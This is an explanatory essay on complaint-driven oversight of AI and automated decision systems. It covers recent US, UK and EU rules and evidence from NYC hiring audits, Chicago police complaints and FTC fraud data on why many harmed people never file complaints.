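# Complaint-driven oversight of AI and the harms of people who never complain

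## How complaint-driven oversight works and where AI is subject to it

Complaint-driven oversight means that someone examines a decision or a system only after a person complains, appeals or asks for review. Much of the oversight of deployed AI works this way. When a lender's software turns down an application or a chat assistant gives a user bad medical advice, normally no human reviews the case. Someone may review it if the applicant or user objects, but otherwise the outcome stands even if it is wrong.

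A complaint here means any report, appeal or request for review that starts an examination. An appeal is a complaint that contests a particular decision, such as a refused insurance claim, and the overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer reverses. A non-complainer is someone who has been harmed by a system but files no complaint for any reason, such as fearing the consequences, not knowing where to write, or not knowing that anything went wrong.

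Overseers can instead look for problems without waiting for a complaint. Health inspectors visit restaurants that no diner has reported, and tax authorities audit some returns at random. The nearest equivalent for automated decisions is random review, in which a person examines decisions picked by chance, whether or not anyone objected.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

The standard terms for this contrast come from political science. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress oversees the agencies to which it delegates power. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for misconduct on its own initiative, mostly by examining a sample of what the agencies do. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, object to them and seek a remedy, and legislators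 respond when someone complains.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had sensible reasons to prefer fire alarms to patrols, whereas critics at the time saw few patrols and concluded that Congress had neglected its duty. A legislator on patrol spends most of the time examining conduct that turns out to be fine. Because a patrol covers only a sample, it also misses violations that hurt constituents. Under a fire-alarm system, the people affected do the searching and bear much of its cost, and legislators spend their time on cases that somebody already cares about.

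This argument applies fairly well to AI. A large company may make millions of automated decisions a year, and no team of auditors could read more than a small fraction of them. The people affected also know things that are not in their files. For example, a lender's software might refuse a woman a loan because a credit database has merged her record with that of someone with the same name. She can spot the mistake as soon as she sees the debts listed, but an auditor reading the same list would see a bad credit history and conclude that the refusal was correct.

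The theory's weak point is its assumption that someone will complain. Hall and Miler (2008), who studied when individual legislators intervene in agency decisions, say the theory holds that disaffected interests will "invariably" sound the alarm. That is a reasonable assumption about a trade association that follows an agency for a living, but much less so about a single person who has received a refusal letter and has no staff, no lawyer and no way to compare the letter with anyone else's. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) notes that both sides of the debate over Congress relied heavily on assumptions, with some scholars equating delegation with abdication and others taking oversight to be sufficient. With AI, too, it is an empirical question how many of the people a system harms complain, and which ones.

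### Colorado and California

Lawmakers have mostly written AI rules without an answer to that question. Colorado is the clearest case, because it first chose something closer to a patrol and then abandoned it. In 2024 it became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI statute, which would have required companies to run risk-management programmes for "high-risk" systems and assess their impact, whether or not anyone had complained. That law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new act replaces the risk-management and impact-assessment duties with notices and consumer rights.

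The replacement covers technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions in fields such as hiring, housing, lending, education and public benefits. Insurers already subject to a separate Colorado statute on algorithms count as compliant, and most of the act does not apply to organisations covered by federal health-privacy law. Before using the technology, the deployer (the organisation that applies it to people) must give notice, and a prominent public posting or a link is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision, the part the technology played in it, and the person's rights. The person may then ask how to correct inaccurate data and request "meaningful human review", which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

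On paper, the reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and may not default to the system's output. But the deployer has to provide this review only on request, so if it wrongly refuses a thousand applicants and ten of them ask for a review, it has to review only those ten cases.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, which creates no new right for individuals to sue. A company normally gets 60 days to cure a violation if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible. For the 2026–27 fiscal year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the work, on the assumption that it would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time post. With that budget, the office will do little monitoring of its own, so enforcement will also depend on people reporting problems. The annual enforcement report, which starts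 in January 2028, must count the actions filed and the cure periods offered, but it need not count adverse decisions, requests for review or reversals. Deployers do have to keep compliance records for three years, so some of the evidence needed for a later inspection should exist.

The start date is 1 January 2027, though two things may soften it. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that the attorney general's draft rules kept the date but came with a promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The Chamber wanted a binding delay of at least twelve months instead. The AI company x.AI has also sued, and Davis Wright Tremaine reported in May that a federal court had barred enforcement against violations occurring up to 14 days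 after it rules on the company's request for an injunction. The order covers both the old law and any replacement passed in that session. On 20 November 2026, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the date obligations begin.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. They apply to fewer systems, since the technology must substantially replace human decision-making, but Zweifel-Keegan notes that they go further on remedies. A business must either let people opt out of the automated process beforehand or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the result, with exceptions that include some hiring and admissions tools. An opt-out comes before any harm, but like a complaint, it has no effect until the individual acts. New York City's older law on hiring software requires a yearly bias audit, though the city has relied largely on complaints to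 enforce it.

### The United Kingdom

Britain loosened its rules on automated decisions in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Organisations could previously make significant decisions about people by purely automated means only in a few situations. They may now do so much more widely, with tighter limits where sensitive data are involved. To do so, they must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations about it, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

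The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), set out how it reads these duties in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO says that an organisation does not satisfy the human-intervention safeguard by spot-checking its automated decisions, because the affected person has to initiate the intervention after receiving information about the decision.

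This is a sound reading of an individual right, because a company should not be able to refuse someone a review on the ground that it audits a sample of other people's cases. But it also means that a company can fully meet the safeguard without ever reviewing a case that nobody disputed. The new safeguards do not directly cover undisputed decisions, though these are still subject to other parts of data protection law, including the duty to assess the impact of risky processing in advance.

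The ICO tells organisations to track the results of human reviews, because if reviewers regularly change decisions, the system itself may be at fault. Tracking how often decisions are overturned may therefore indirectly help people who never complain. How well this works depends on whether the people who ask for review run into the same faults as the people who do not.

Since 19 June 2026, British organisations that control personal data have also had to run a complaints process. CMS's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a law firm's summary, lists the main duties: accept data protection complaints through any channel, including social media; acknowledge each within 30 days; investigate in proportion to the problem; and report the outcome without undue delay. These duties make it easier to complain and might well raise the number of people who do, but the process still starts only when someone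 complains.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act combines complaints with something closer to active monitoring. *Obligations regarding other AI systems*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that under Article 85 anyone with reason to believe that somebody has infringed the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. The authority takes complaints into account in its work, which is weaker than a duty to decide each one.

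*Article 86* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets a person demand an explanation when a deployer relies on a high-risk system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, but not those used in critical infrastructure. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not itself entitle anyone to a new decision, although EU data protection law separately provides for human intervention in some fully automated decisions. An explanation can still help people challenge a decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer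 organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they have no insight into why the company made it.

Besides these rights, the AI Act imposes duties that apply even when no one complains. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor how it performs after it goes on the market, and Article 26 requires deployers to monitor it in use. Providers must also report serious incidents, a narrow category. These duties are a form of patrol, but providers are inspecting their own products and deployers their own use of them.

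The Act's general date of application remains 2 August 2026. In July 2026, however, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the sections that classify high-risk systems and set out the main requirements for them. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and only one of the harmonised standards was out.

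The postponement does not affect the chapter containing Articles 72, 85 and 86, so the right to complain is available now. The right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026, but it is tied to "high-risk" systems, and the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Whether anyone can rely on the right before then is unsettled, and the same uncertainty affects the provider's monitoring duty. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is not due until September 2027.

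If the first unit of a given model went on the market before the high-risk rules take effect, the rules apply to that model only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. So for several years, some of the AI that decides on jobs and credit in Europe may be subject to the Act's complaint procedure but to little of its routine monitoring.

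### What a complaint count measures

All these regimes will produce complaints, and officials and companies will be tempted to read the number of complaints as a measure of harm. It is a measure of three things multiplied together:

complaints = exposure × harm rate × filing rate

Exposure is the number of people, decisions or conversations that the harm could have affected. The harm rate is the share of them that it did affect. The filing rate is the share of harmed people who file a complaint. The formula holds exactly if only people who suffered the harm file complaints and each files at most once.

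That last condition is a simplification, and it can mislead. If some unharmed people also complain, the total gains a second term: exposure × (1 − harm rate) × the rate at which unharmed people file. Unharmed people usually far outnumber harmed ones, so even a small filing rate among them can matter. The simple version is still the right place to start because it isolates the problem caused by harmed people not complaining.

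A hypothetical agency uses software to make one decision about each of 100,000 people, half in group A and half in group B. The software harms 4% of group A and 8% of group B. People in group A are fairly used to dealing with bureaucracy, and 15% of those harmed complain, compared with only 2% in group B. Reviewers correct 90% of the decisions they receive complaints about.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
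|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions (exposure) | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Harm rate | 4% | 8% | 6% |
| People harmed | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Filing rate | 15% | 2% | 6.3% |
| Complaints | 300 | 80 | 380 |
| Share of all harm | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Share of all complaints | 79% | 21% | 100% |
| Harms put right | 270 | 72 | 342 |
| Harmed people left without a remedy | 1,730 | 3,928 | 5,658 |

Group A sends 79% of the complaints, while group B bears 67% of the harm. An official who saw only the complaints would conclude that the software treats group A nearly four times as badly, when it actually harms group B at twice the rate. This reversal happens whenever the gap in filing rates (here 15% against 2%, a factor of 7.5) is larger than the gap in harm rates (here a factor of 2). It is an example of selection bias, the error that arises when recorded cases differ systematically from unrecorded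 ones. Incident databases, which collect reported AI harms, usually from news stories or submissions, are open to the same error.

More complaints of the same kind would not solve this problem, because the count determines only the product of the harm rate and the filing rate. Group B's 80 complaints fit a harm rate of 8% and a filing rate of 2%, but they fit 1.6% and 10% equally well, or 0.16% and 100%. Trends can mislead for the same reason. If the agency opened a help desk that doubled group B's filing rate to 4%, its complaints would rise from 80 to 160, and the software would seem to be getting worse even if the harm rate had not changed.

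Complaints are still useful, and the same numbers illustrate the advantage McCubbins and Schwartz saw in them. The 380 complaints lead reviewers to 380 harmful decisions. At an overall harm rate of 6%, reviewers would have to read more than 6,300 randomly chosen files to find as many. But random review could show that group B has the higher harm rate. An overseer can get both benefits from two-phase sampling, which means reviewing every complaint and a random sample of the cases without one, then weighting the two sets of results to represent everybody.

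Better complaint handling barely changes the bottom row of the table. If the reviewers put right every complaint, 38 more people would get a remedy, and 5,620 of the 6,000 would still get nothing.

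## Why harmed people do not file

People harmed by a system have to get through several steps before they can decide whether to file a complaint, and many drop out early, often because they never learn that something went wrong. A low filing rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that most of them thought the harm did not matter much.

The sociology of law's classic account of the first steps is *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980–81), in which William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat called them naming, blaming and claiming. Naming happens when someone realises that an experience has injured them. For example, shipyard workers who installed insulation had long taken it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years, and asbestosis became a basis for compensation only once they began to see this as a problem. Blaming means holding somebody else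 responsible, which turns the injury into a grievance. People who blame themselves or bad luck do not reach this stage. Claiming means taking the grievance to whoever seems responsible and asking for a remedy. Courts and agencies see only cases that have passed through all three stages, so Felstiner, Abel and Sarat urged researchers to study the earlier stages too.

Automated systems make the middle of this sequence harder because a person may blame a human official, or nobody, for something that software did. The table below divides the route into seven steps, starting with 1,000 people whom a hiring tool has wrongly rejected. In the table, 70% of those who reach each step get past it, a figure chosen purely for illustration.

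| Step | How a rejected applicant might drop out | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the harm | Hears nothing and assumes the employer filled no vacancy | 700 |
| Recognises it as wrong | Assumes the other applicants were better | 490 |
| Attributes it to an automated system | Thinks a recruiter read the application | 343 |
| Knows where to complain | Has never heard of the responsible agency | 240 |
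| Judges it worth the effort and risk | Wants to apply to the same employer again | 168 |
| Files | Gives up on a confusing form | 118 |
| Reaches the right office | Gets sent to a different agency | 82 |

Only 12% of the harmed people have filed after six of these steps (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12), even though no single step looks like much of a barrier. The seventh step, reaching the right office, reduces this to 8%, because a report sent to the wrong office starts no examination and is missing from the complaint count just as if the person had stayed silent. The steps don't have to be independent for this multiplication to be valid, because each percentage applies only to the people who got past the previous step.

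Small differences between groups compound in the same way, so two groups can file at very different rates without having very different attitudes to complaining. In the hypothetical agency above, group A had a filing rate of 15% and group B one of 2%. If filing takes seven steps, and each group is equally likely to pass every step, those rates mean that group A passes each step 76% of the time and group B 57%.

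Fixing a single step may also help less than hoped. If everybody got past one of the first six steps, the share who file would rise from 12% to 17%. The filing rate also can't exceed the pass rate at the worst step. If only 1% of harmed people notice the harm, even a perfect hotline will receive complaints from at most 1% of them.

The main obstacle to filing varies by field. Many patients do not know that they can appeal an insurer's refusal, while users of chat assistants may be satisfied with advice that harms them.

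### Harms that people cannot see

People who do not complain include those who know about the harm and decide not to file, and those who have no way of knowing about it. A rejected job applicant usually belongs to the second group. She gets at most a short email, and does not see the score the software gave her or the applications it ranked above hers. Someone who was never shown a vacancy by an advertising system has even less to go on, because she sees no sign that anything happened.

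Seeing her own file might not help the applicant, because some harms show up only when many cases are compared. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the usual measure, the "impact ratio", with a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The ratio is the women's 40% divided by the men's 50%, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb.

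Suppose a fair tool would have advanced 50 of the women as well. Women then got ten fewer interviews than they should have. But the actual tool rejected 60 women, and none of them can tell from her own rejection whether she should have had one of those ten interviews. Even a reviewer who reopened her case might find the decision defensible, since many borderline applicants could reasonably be either advanced or rejected.

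### New York City's notices

New York City tried to make hiring software more visible with Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023. The law covers "automated employment decision tools" used in hiring and promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers must have an independent auditor check such a tool every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

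*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested whether job seekers could find these documents. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

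The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants. They also struggled to tell audit reports from privacy policies, diversity statements and pay reports. Only 31% of the documents they flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports, even though they had just had training in what to look for.

The low numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Employers judge for themselves whether this applies, so two could use identical software and only one fall under the law, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers wrote to them, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

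Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit means a violation, an exempt tool or no tool at all. This blocks complaints at the third step in the table. An applicant who finds no notice still does not know whether software assessed her, so she can hardly report the employer for failing to tell her.

Employers may also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. At $1,500 a day, a violation costs at most $547,500 a year. Posting an audit that shows large racial differences gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination, which could cost far more. In a companion study to *Null Compliance*, several auditing firms said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits were below 0.8, as one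 would expect if employers mostly published favorable audits, though this does not prove that they did.

A longer search also found few audits. Gerchick and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and by early November 2024 had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, but some of that software will fall outside the law, so the two percentages can't be used to calculate a violation rate. The city kept no central collection of audits, and some employers overwrote the previous year's audit with the new one.

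In this larger set, 53% of audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, so unflattering results do sometimes appear. Even then, an applicant may learn little about the employer that rejected her. The law lets employers that use the same tool pool their data, so a posted audit may contain few or none of that employer's decisions.

### The comptroller's audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The fullest summary of the audit's methods is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits under the law and stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but law firms describe the main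 findings similarly.

New York has more than eight million residents, but the department received only two complaints about hiring software in those two years, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

The auditors placed test calls to 311, the city's general hotline, to see what happened to people who tried to complain. RiskTemplate reports that operators routed three of 12 calls correctly, sent eight to the state labor department, and told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. DLA Piper gives the same failure rate, 75%. Most of the test calls did not appear in the city's records as complaints about hiring tools, and the online instructions did not explain how to file such a complaint.

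If real callers succeeded at the same rate and complained only by phone, two complaints would correspond to about eight attempts. Twelve calls is a small sample, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%, which would mean between four and 36 attempts. Even 36 would be very few for two years, so bad routing cannot be the main reason for the lack of complaints. Either the great majority of people with grounds for complaint never called, or there was little to complain about.

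The department leaned towards the second explanation, telling the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But the auditors had rechecked one of the department's own reviews, in which staff had looked at the published bias audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The auditors identified at least 17 potential violations among the same companies, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting.

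No court or agency has confirmed these potential violations, and one company may account for several. Still, the comparison probably understates the problem across the city, because the 32 names came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with published audits. An employer that used a covered tool and posted nothing would not have been on the list.

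Timko and Schmidt report that the department agreed to adopt ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer filing instructions, staff training, better tracking of complaints and more thorough reviews of bias audits. It declined to research why it gets so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. The department said it relies on complaints because its resources are limited.

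Limited resources are a fair reason not to inspect every employer, but a weaker reason not to find out why complaints are missing, since the department's whole approach depends on them. The promised improvements to filing will mostly help people who already know that a covered tool assessed them and believe the employer broke the rules.

It is also unclear how much the department could do on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues say that the law gives it no proactive powers of investigation, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely uses it. The review of 32 companies suggests that the department can at least check what employers post publicly. Finding out whether an employer with no posted audit uses a covered tool is harder and may require a subpoena.

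The department has changed since the audit. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a more aggressive department under Commissioner Sam Levine, with more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus that includes algorithmic decision-making. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, warn employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk, because violations of Local Law 144 often come to light only through structured reviews, not individual complaints.

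### A complaint office that moved

Most people harmed by hiring software never form a grievance. The later steps toward filing a complaint are easier to study when people know exactly what happened to them and whom they blame, as people who complain about the police usually do. An office move in Chicago provided an unusually clean test of how much the effort of filing matters.

From 2007 the city's Independent Police Review Authority collected complaints about officers. People could start a complaint by phone, in writing, online or by speaking to a supervisor at any police station. From the end of 2010, they also had to go to the agency's only office and sign a sworn statement. If they did not, the agency ended the investigation, recorded the allegation as "not sustained" and kept it out of the officer's disciplinary history.

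On 19 December 2011 the agency moved from the South Side to the Near West Side, about five miles away. The old office was near two subway lines and an expressway, while the new one had bus service but no subway. The trip became longer for people in the mostly Black neighbourhoods of the South Side and shorter for people on the Near West Side. *Going the Extra Mile* (Ba, 2020) used the move to estimate how distance affects the chance that a complainant signs.

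Ba had data on 6,763 civilian complaints about incidents between January 2011 and July 2014. He compared signing in each police beat, a small patrol area, before and after the move, and checked whether it fell more in beats that were now farther from the office. Comparing each beat with itself removes the effect of lasting differences between neighbourhoods, such as income. The method still relies on the assumption that signing would have followed similar trends across the city if the office had not moved. As a check, Ba repeated the analysis as if the move had happened in May 2011 and found only small, statistically insignificant effects.

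The table gives his estimates for an extra 3.6 miles (one standard deviation of distance). He reports percentages relative to the average signing rate, so the last column converts them into approximate percentage points.

| Complaints | Average share signed | Relative fall | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All civilian complaints | 46% | 8.6% | 4 |
| Serious complaints | 52% | 6.2% | 3 |
| Failure to provide service | 31% | 16.3% | 5 |
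| Failure to provide service, Black complainants | 25% | 40.3% | 10 |

The "serious" complaints allege misconduct such as excessive force, verbal abuse or an unlawful search, and tend to come from people whom officers treated as suspects. Complaints about failure to provide service come from people who wanted help, and allege, for instance, that officers were slow to answer an emergency call or did not arrest a suspect. Distance discouraged this second group much more than the first.

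Distance also affected Black complainants most. Across all kinds of complaint, an extra 3.6 miles reduced signing by 10.6% among Black complainants. The estimate for Hispanic complainants was about half that and not statistically significant, and the estimate for white complainants was close to zero. The racial differences are less certain for serious complaints, where no group's result was statistically significant on its own.

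There are two reasons for caution. The data do not include complainants' addresses, so Ba measured distance from the place of the incident, which is only a rough guide to how far complainants had to travel. The result also depends on comparing each beat with itself. When he compared near and distant incidents across the city, the effect shrank to between 2.3% and 3.5% and was mostly insignificant. The within-beat comparison is better because neighbourhoods near the office differed from distant ones in many other ways.

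Everyone in these data had already noticed the harm, blamed an officer, found the agency and begun to file, yet more than half did not finish. The losses also changed the mix of cases. Someone who read only the signed complaints would have seen a smaller share about police failing to help after the move, even if the police were helping no more than before.

Ba's simulations partly support the view that requiring a sworn statement filters out weak complaints. He estimated that without the requirement, the agency would investigate about 5% more serious complaints and 38% more complaints about service. Investigators would uphold 8.1% more of the service complaints, so the requirement was keeping out some valid ones. The share of serious allegations upheld would fall by 9.8%, which suggests that the additional serious cases would be weaker on average. These figures come from a model of how complainants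 and investigators behave, so they deserve less weight than the effects of the move itself.

Whether a complaint is worth the trouble also depends on the chance of success and on who benefits. A successful complainant in Chicago received no compensation through this process, so much of the benefit went to people who encountered the officer later. Investigators upheld 2.7% of Black complainants' allegations of constitutional violations, compared with 11.1% for Hispanic complainants and 30.4% for white complainants. Yet Ba estimated that Black complainants would give up about twice as much time as others to complete a complaint, so their lower signing rate is poor evidence that they cared less.

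Fear alone can keep harmed people from filing. Ba suggests that people in Hispanic neighbourhoods may avoid complaining because contact with the authorities could expose undocumented relatives or friends. A defendant awaiting trial may worry that a complaint against the arresting officer will lead to heavier charges. Complaints about automated decisions also often go to an organisation that still has power over the person complaining, such as the employer of a worker who objects to the software that sets her shifts.

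### Why the remedies differ

Someone in Chicago who never made it to the office needed a shorter trip or a way to sign from home. More generally, people who know about a harm but do not file may come forward if filing takes less time, the law protects them from retaliation, or a union or advice centre can complain for them. These changes would not help an applicant who does not know that software ranked her too low.

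Some of the people who do not know would complain if somebody told them. Colorado's notices of adverse decisions should help them with two of the steps in the first table: attributing the harm to a system and knowing what to do about it. The EU's right to an explanation comes later in the sequence, since it belongs to people who already believe a decision has harmed them.

An applicant cannot learn from either kind of disclosure how the software treated everybody else. To find a harm that is visible only when applicants are compared, someone has to examine many decisions together or submit test applications that differ in a single trait. These are also the only ways to find the people who never saw an advertisement. The advertiser cannot notify them of an adverse decision because it has no record of making one.

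## Who files complaints: evidence from consumer protection, wages and building enforcement

The simplest way to study who complains is to compare complaints per resident in different places, but that rate depends on both how often residents are harmed and how often victims file. To separate the two, a researcher needs a count of victims that does not come from complaints.

Few such counts exist, and none of the ones below are about AI. They come from fraud cases in which investigators obtained the company's customer list, from household surveys that record wages, and from surveys that ask people whether they have experienced fraud or discrimination.

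### Complaints per resident and per victim

Devesh Raval, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has counted complaints per resident and per victim. The two methods give opposite results for Black neighbourhoods.

*Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (Raval, 2019) measures complaints per resident, using 7.1 million complaints from 2014 to 2018. The data come from a database that pools complaints to the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Better Business Bureaus (private bodies that take complaints about companies) and several other organisations. Raval matched complainants' zip codes to census data, so the results describe areas, not individuals. With income, education, age and other factors held fixed, an all-Black area has 43% more complaints per resident than an area with no Black residents, and an all-Hispanic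 area has 37% fewer than an area with no Hispanic residents. An official with only these figures might conclude that Hispanic areas have relatively few consumer problems.

In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, Raval (2018) measured how often fraud victims complain, using nine completed cases in which the FTC had both the company's customer records and at least 150 complaints. The companies had, for example, charged payday-loan applicants and given them nothing in return, sold fake computer-security scans or promised business opportunities that never materialised. Raval treated every affected customer as a victim and divided complaints by victims to get the filing rate. It ranged from 0.35 complaints per 1,000 victims, in a case with 12 million victims who typically lost $40 to $90, to 144 per 1,000 in a case where the average loss was about $2,800.

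Raval then estimated how an area's make-up affects complaints per resident and victims per resident. The filing rate is complaints divided by victims, so it falls when victims rise by a larger proportion than complaints. In his model, a change in a characteristic multiplies the filing rate by exp((β_C − β_V) × change), where β_C is the characteristic's coefficient for complaints and β_V its coefficient for victims.

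In the model, the filing rate is 61% lower in an area where all residents are Black than in one where none are. For Hispanic residents, the difference is 43%. These comparisons are extreme, since few Americans live in areas that are almost entirely Black or almost entirely Hispanic. In an area that is half Black, the rate is about 38% lower than in one with no Black residents. The estimate for Black areas was negative in all nine cases and statistically significant in six. For Hispanic areas it was negative in seven and significant in five.

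The two payday-loan cases, Platinum and Ideal, show how an area can have more complaints per resident but fewer per victim. For these cases and a third, PHLG, the table compares zip codes where most residents are Black with the national average, which is set at 1. The figures are not adjusted for income or any other factor.

| Case | Victims per resident | Complaints per resident | Filing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
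| Platinum (payday-loan applicants) | 2.85 | 1.42 | 0.50 |
| Ideal (payday-loan applicants) | 2.62 | 1.82 | 0.69 |
| PHLG (money transfers to impostors) | 2.20 | 2.45 | 1.11 |

In the Platinum case, victims in majority-Black areas were only half as likely to complain, but these areas had nearly three times as many victims, so they filed 42% more complaints per resident than average. PHLG is the exception, possibly because, unlike in the other cases, about 90% of its complaints went to Western Union and MoneyGram, the firms that had transferred the money. People in Black areas may be more willing to complain to a business that handled their payment than to an agency, though one case can't establish that.

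The choice of agency also affects who seems to complain. Raval compared complaints about banks, debt collectors, credit bureaus and credit cards across organisations. All-Black areas filed 276% more such complaints per resident with the CFPB than areas with no Black residents, but only 100% more with the FTC. Areas full of college graduates filed 260% more with the CFPB than areas with none, while education made almost no difference at the FTC or the Better Business Bureaus. Researchers often use the CFPB's complaints because they are public, but using them alone gives a misleading picture of who complains about finance.

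### Trust or information

Victims in Black and Hispanic areas may file less often because they lack information, in which case a clearer website or a publicity campaign might close the gap. They may also expect nothing good to come of filing, which publicity would do little to change. Raval tried to distinguish these explanations with the comparisons below, which show how much lower the filing rate is in an area that is 100% Black or Hispanic than in one that is 0%.

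| Complaints compared | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Small losses (about $30 to $110) | 52% | 76% |
| Large losses (over $2,000 on average) | 80% | 47% |
| Sent to government agencies | 82% | 58% |
| Sent to Better Business Bureaus | 51% | 71% |

Someone who has lost thousands of dollars will almost certainly notice and has good reason to find out where to complain. So if a lack of information explained the gap in complaints, the gap should shrink when losses are large. It grew in Black areas but shrank in Hispanic areas, so a lack of information may explain more of the gap in Hispanic areas than Raval's overall conclusion suggests.

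The test also has a weakness, because all the large-loss cases involved business opportunities or coaching. A customer who pays for coaching and earns nothing knows she lost money, but she may blame her own business skills rather than suspect fraud. In his 2019 paper, Raval makes the same point about victims of pyramid schemes. A large loss is therefore good evidence that a victim knew she had lost money, but weaker evidence that she knew she had been defrauded.

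Distrust of government does not seem to be the main reason either. In the General Social Survey, a long-running US poll, Black and Hispanic respondents were slightly more likely than white ones to say that government administrators can be trusted. The filing gap was also large for complaints to the Better Business Bureaus, which are private. The table shows a bigger gap for government complaints in Black areas, but the two rows cover different mixes of cases. Within the Ideal case, which had many complaints of both kinds, the falls were similar, at 70% for government agencies and 63% for the bureaus.

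The remaining explanation is trust in other people. In the same poll, 39% of white respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with 16% of Black and 17% of Hispanic respondents. Complaining about a fraud mostly helps future customers, so people who feel excluded from society may see less point in it. Raval calls the evidence for this explanation "limited". He reached it largely by elimination and had no measure of how much individual victims trusted other people.

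Raval's results count against two other explanations for the gap in Hispanic areas, language barriers and fear of immigration enforcement. Either should make the gap wider where more residents are foreign-born. But as the Hispanic share rose, the filing rate fell by 57% in areas where 10% of residents were born abroad and increased by 52% where half were. These estimates are imprecise, partly because areas with many Hispanic residents tend to have many immigrants. They also concern complaints about sellers, so Ba's suggestion that fear of exposing undocumented relatives deters complaints about the Chicago police could still be right.

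### Fraud victims who complain to the seller

Raval's cases include only frauds that the authorities pursued. Surveys can also capture frauds they did not pursue, if the victims realise that something went wrong. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) combines three FTC surveys, from 2005, 2011 and 2017. In about 45% of instances, victims had complained to somebody other than family and friends. Most of these complaints never reached a public authority: 30% of victims complained to the seller or manufacturer and about 12% to a bank, card company or other payment provider, but only 4.8% to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau.

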